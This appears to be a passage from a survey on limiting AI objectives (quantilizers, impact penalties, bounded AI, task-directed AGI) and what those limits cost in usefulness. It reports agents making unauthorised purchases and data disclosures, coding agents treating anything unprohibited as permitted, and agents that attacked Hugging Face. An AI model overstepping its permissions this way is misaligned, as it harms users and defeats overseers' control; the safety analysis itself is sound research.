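The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths but its disclosures of data by less than two fifths. This is probably because a purchase is a definite event that a rule can name. Whether a message gives away private information depends on who receives it and why, so a short rule leaves more to the agent's judgement. Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, and adding the policy to Astra made little further difference overall, so in this test, at least, better training helped more than the written rule.

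When OpenAI examined misbehaviour in coding work, however, it found that agents' judgement usually failed because they were eager to finish the task and treated anything not clearly prohibited as permitted. A list of prohibitions works badly with such an agent because no list is complete. Developers can instead allow only what they have listed, so they don't have to foresee every danger. AISI's stricter instructions took this form, so a missing prohibition can't explain the attacks that Astra still completed under them.

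## What the limits cost in usefulness

Every limit on an objective rules out some useful actions. A list of permitted actions, for example, blocks harmful actions but also useful ones that nobody thought to include. An email program that may only read and file messages can't delete its owner's archive, but it also can't cancel her hotel booking when her flight is canceled.

### One setting for each limit

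Each limit has a setting that designers can move towards caution or towards performance.

| Limit | Setting | More cautious | What caution gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Score that a plan must reach | Lower | Results better than "good enough" |
| Quantilizing | Fraction q | Higher | Solutions that people rarely find |
| Impact penalty | Strength λ | Higher | Useful changes, and eventually all action |
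| Short horizon | Number of steps ahead | Lower | Plans that pay off late, unless an overseer recognises them |
| Closed domain | Permitted actions and information | Fewer | Tasks that cross the boundary |

A task requires some minimum capability, and a limited system becomes dangerous above some level. If the task's minimum is below the dangerous level, designers can look for a setting between the two. If it is above, every setting leaves the system useless for that task or unsafe.

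How much usefulness is lost depends on the comparison. In the traffic simulator, the system without a penalty did far worse than human drivers, so adding the penalty lost nothing compared with leaving it out. Compared with a system trained on the true reward, the system with the penalty gave up about 15 per cent of the possible gain.

### What developers expect to pay

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that satisficers and quantilizers would lose too much performance to be worthwhile, because they weaken all of a system's planning and execution. This objection is strongest if designers apply the same limit to every decision. A bookkeeping system could instead search freely for the quickest way to sort receipts and use a strict limit only for payments, but its designers would have to know which decisions are dangerous.

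The researchers also expect short horizons to make agents less useful, since a simple version could leave them unable to make long-term plans. Approval from an overseer may recover some of this loss. The researchers add that nobody had tested most of these methods in the most advanced systems, except for short horizons combined with approval, so their conclusions about satisficers and quantilizers are predictions.

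They are much more optimistic about limiting a system to well-defined tasks and a fixed set of resources. They argue that inventing cures or dealing with climate change requires deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. A self-driving car can do all the driving while the passenger chooses the destination and can stop the car at any time. This kind of limit reduces usefulness less because it doesn't restrict how hard the system can search within its task.

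However, supervision takes users' time. Today's agents make enough mistakes that users often have to check their work anyway. As agents become more reliable, each check will prevent fewer mistakes but take just as long, so users will have more reason to skip it.

In Overman and Bayati's text-adventure experiment, the agent earned 19 points more without a penalty than when it always took the cautious action. It kept about a quarter of that gain with a target of 5 per cent violations, three quarters with a target of 10 per cent, and all of it with a target of 15 per cent. These shares are very rough, because each average has a margin of 7 to 13 points, and the agent may have gained nothing at the 5 per cent target. The researchers suggest that ethical play often led to high rewards in this game, which would mean that caution reduced rewards less than usual.

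Overman and Bayati also show why poor overseers make a system less useful. Let B be the largest advantage in score that any action has over the cautious one, and let κ be the smallest penalty that the overseers give to any harmful action. A penalty strength of

λ = B/κ

is then enough to rule out every harmful action. If B is 8 and κ is 4, λ can be 2, and the agent may still take a harmless action with a penalty of 1 if its advantage is more than 2. Errors by the overseers can lower κ by up to twice their total size. Errors that add up to 1 could therefore reduce κ to 2, which raises the necessary λ to 4. The same harmless action would then need an advantage of more than 4.

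### How cautious to be

Designers who accept some loss of usefulness still have to decide how strict the limit should be. In *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?*, Armstrong argues that they have no principled way to decide. A quantilizer behaves like a maximiser when q is close to 0 and like its base policy when q is 1. For values in between, its results depend on the true objective, which nobody can write down.

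Suppose designers don't know whether there is a loophole that makes true value collapse when q falls below 0.05. If there is no loophole, the system is safe at much lower values of q, but it doesn't improve noticeably on its base policy until q falls below 0.01. The designers therefore can't choose a q that is certain to be both safe and useful.

If designers mainly want to keep true value above a floor, they can set q to 0.05 and accept that the system may achieve very little. But this works only if they know which choice is the cautious one. Armstrong imagines an AI that finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. Leaving it alone is wise if the button launches missiles and disastrous if it cancels a launch.

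*Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that accepting more risk will seem to improve a quantilizer's performance until it fails, possibly with no earlier sign of trouble. A developer who keeps lowering q while the results improve may therefore stop too late.

Mixing a cautious objective with a little maximising does not avoid the choice either. Suppose a factory system's score is 0.999 times a caution rating, which runs from 0 to 1, plus 0.001 times the number of paperclips. Giving up all caution lowers the score by 0.999, while making a thousand extra paperclips raises it by 1. Paperclips can outweigh caution despite their tiny weight because their number has no upper limit. Designers could cap the number that counts, or give the system only a one-in-a-thousand chance of maximising at each choice. The second option still leaves a 63 per cent chance that it maximises at least once in a thousand choices.

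### Tasks large enough to matter

A well-chosen setting is of little use if the system can't do anything important. Yudkowsky calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. A sponge is very safe, he writes, but building one does not prevent a competitor from destroying the world six months later. His argument has three steps:

1. Soon after the leading developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, several others will be able to do so too.
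2. A limited system therefore prevents disaster only if it can stop them, which he calls a *pivotal act*.
3. Any system that can perform a pivotal act is powerful enough to be dangerous if its safety measures fail.

To show how much power he has in mind, Yudkowsky uses the example of destroying every graphics processor in the world, since developers train AI on these chips. He does not recommend this and calls it a mild overestimate of what would be necessary. He also sets a very low bar for safety, and would accept a system that performed a pivotal act with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He therefore doesn't think the difficulty comes from demanding too much safety.

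Yudkowsky supports the third step by arguing that if a weak system could perform a pivotal act, people could probably do it now without AI. This doesn't quite follow, because a system may be far better than people at one kind of work and harmless at everything else. Yudkowsky replies that such narrow skill is hard to produce, because the best methods for solving a problem generalise to other problems. His example is that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

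Builders who follow the minimality principle on Arbital would need a less capable system, but Yudkowsky thinks even that system would not be weak enough to be harmless.

Yudkowsky's argument concerns what it would take to stop other developers, so it doesn't show that limited systems are useless for ordinary work. A clinic benefits from a safe scheduling system even if the system does nothing about AI elsewhere. People might also restrain developers through laws and treaties. Yudkowsky thinks this would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. A delay could still be valuable if researchers used it well, and limited systems might help them.

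### The Bounded AI conjecture

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz is more hopeful about narrow skill. He imagines a space with one dimension for each capability, such as chemistry or persuasion. Some combinations of capabilities are enough to deliver a large share of the benefits people expect from superintelligence, and some are enough to cause a catastrophe that nobody can interrupt. He conjectures that there is a zone between these two thresholds, and he calls systems designed to stay within such limits *Bounded AI*.

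His example of an existing system is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. It could remove bottlenecks in biological research but will not cause an existential catastrophe by itself. He also describes a laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs and tests them on cells or miniature organs. It needs to know chemistry, but not how to persuade people or copy itself to another computer. A person or a separate non-AI system would check each experiment before it ran.

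The limits have to cover the whole system, because a model can gain new abilities when developers connect it to tools. If designers aren't sure where the danger starts, they also need to be able to interrupt the system, which means noticing its effects and acting before the damage becomes unacceptable.

AlphaFold is good evidence that a narrow system can be very useful without being catastrophic. It is weaker evidence that agents can be, because their useful and dangerous skills may be nearly the same. In another of Mateusz's examples, a software agent has to write programs but must be unable to insert back doors deliberately. Separating those two abilities is about as hard as separating the ability to drive red cars from the ability to drive blue ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had been working on cybersecurity problems that required skills similar to those used in the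 attack.

Mateusz argues that an AI can be strong in one area without being strong in another. His example is o1, an OpenAI model that could answer PhD-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. He acknowledges that such gaps may not last. Developers usually try to close them, so accidental weaknesses are a poor basis for a safety limit. Deliberately leaving subjects out of a model's training would be more dependable, but would make the model less useful to people who want help with those subjects.

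The proposal also rules out bounded AI in some useful domains. Mateusz calls a domain *high-risk* if the skills that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. He considers such domains common, and his examples include medical research, psychotherapy and self-driving cars. Bounded AI could still work in a high-risk domain that designers understand well. He excludes domains that are poorly understood and where the possible damage is large, such as AI safety research, although a system might do parts of that research if people can check them reliably.

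This exclusion could be a serious loss, because *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that safety researchers may need AI assistance to keep up if AI progress accelerates sharply. In that case, limited systems would be least available for the work that might make less limited systems safe. Mateusz leaves open how large the usable zone is and whether it exists.

### Whether values come back in

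Limiting what a system can do still leaves many decisions within the task. Developing a new cancer drug, for example, involves deciding how much pain an extra month of life is worth and whether trials may include children. If the instructions don't cover these questions, the system might cause more pain or put children at risk to get a higher score. Otherwise it can leave things as they are, ask a person, or predict what the person would answer. Asking and predicting both make the system rely on people's values again, and it can't develop a new treatment while leaving everything as it is.

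In the discussion below Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Yudkowsky argues that a single task needs much less information about values, and gives the smaller task of making a burrito as an example. A system could make one without knowing what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. It would avoid unnecessary effects and report any large ones it expected, so people could check them. It might avoid some harmless effects and ask some needless questions, but it wouldn't need a complete account of harm.

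Christiano doubts that anyone can define harm avoidance without predicting what users would call a harm. He prefers a system that occasionally asks for instructions and otherwise follows the ones it predicts a person would give. He expects most of its mistakes to be harmless, because it doesn't need a subtle understanding of a user's values to predict that she won't order her own death. Yudkowsky objects that a powerful search might find a plan that would kill the user but that she would approve by mistake. Christiano agrees that this could happen if the system optimised its plans to win approval, but he thinks designers should never build it that way.

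Yudkowsky's approach seems sufficient for a burrito, because the task has few large effects. But a successful cancer drug would change hospital budgets, pensions and the work of thousands of people. The system would have to report all of these effects, and somebody would have to decide which were acceptable. Tasks with larger effects therefore tend to require more information about values, and a pivotal act would have enormous effects.

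### Learning preferences during the work

Even if people have to supply information about their values, they don't have to supply it all at the start. Marklund and colleagues observe that keeping a system close to a base policy and stopping its training early both limit what it learns about its environment, which reduces both the danger from a bad proxy and the value the system can produce. As a possible alternative, they suggest updating the proxy while the system works. People can comment on what it does, the system can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may learn what people want directly from its environment.

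Waiting until the system knows which outcomes it can reach can greatly reduce the information needed to identify a safe one. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. But this works only if people can tell which outcomes are safe, and they may not be able to when the system proposes something that no expert understands.

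Asking people also takes time. Christiano argues that a system that needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision would be at a great disadvantage, especially if people need help from other AI systems to decide. If a decision raises ten questions, and the assistant that helps with each one asks ten more, people face a hundred questions at the second level and a thousand at the third. A system can avoid this growth by predicting most of the answers, but that brings back the risk of prediction errors.

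An objective learned in this way is no longer simple. "Do what the owner would approve of" is a short instruction, but it specifies nothing for a machine that doesn't have a lot of information about the owner. The objective can still be bounded. An email program that has to deal with Friday's backlog and asks about unclear messages has a task it can finish, even if its criteria for a good result become very detailed.

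Designers also still need to limit what the system does before they correct it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats writing an objective as a repeated process in which designers expect to make mistakes and fix them. Fixing the objective doesn't help if the system has already made the right outcome impossible. The paper's remedy is attainable utility preservation. It worked with random goals in gridworlds, which suggests that some protection is possible before the system has learned much about people's values. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

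### Competitive pressure

Developers may reject a limit even if its benefits to society outweigh its costs. Suppose a company's bookkeeping agent requires a person to approve 60 payments a day. At five minutes each, this takes five hours and costs £150 in wages. A rival agent needs no approval, but once every 200 working days it makes a mistake that costs the company £20,000 and other people £30,000. These mistakes cost the company an average of £100 a day, so the rival is cheaper for it. With the harm to other people included, the average is £250 a day, so the agent that requires approval is better for society.

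If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would prefer the limited agent. Liability laws can therefore change which systems sell, as can rules that require limits on every agent. Mateusz suggests regulators could require developers in high-risk domains to specify which capabilities a system must lack. Such measures work best for harm that is frequent enough to estimate and small enough that a company can pay for it. They give much less protection against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible.

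Mateusz believes that the largest AI companies are not interested in systems that are safe because they are bounded, and expects them to keep developing whatever looks most profitable. He hopes they would change course if somebody showed that bounded systems could bring most of the benefits with little loss of short-term profit. A commenter under his post objects that persuading the leading companies wouldn't be enough, because many others will eventually be able to build powerful systems. Developers are more likely to accept a limit that reduces usefulness only slightly, which is a reason to measure the reduction on realistic work before asking companies to adopt the limit.

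Developers sometimes accept a loss of usefulness, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding one model until a better one is ready is a temporary loss, but a developer that adopted a permanent limit would have to accept the loss in every later model, even while competitors sold systems without that limit.
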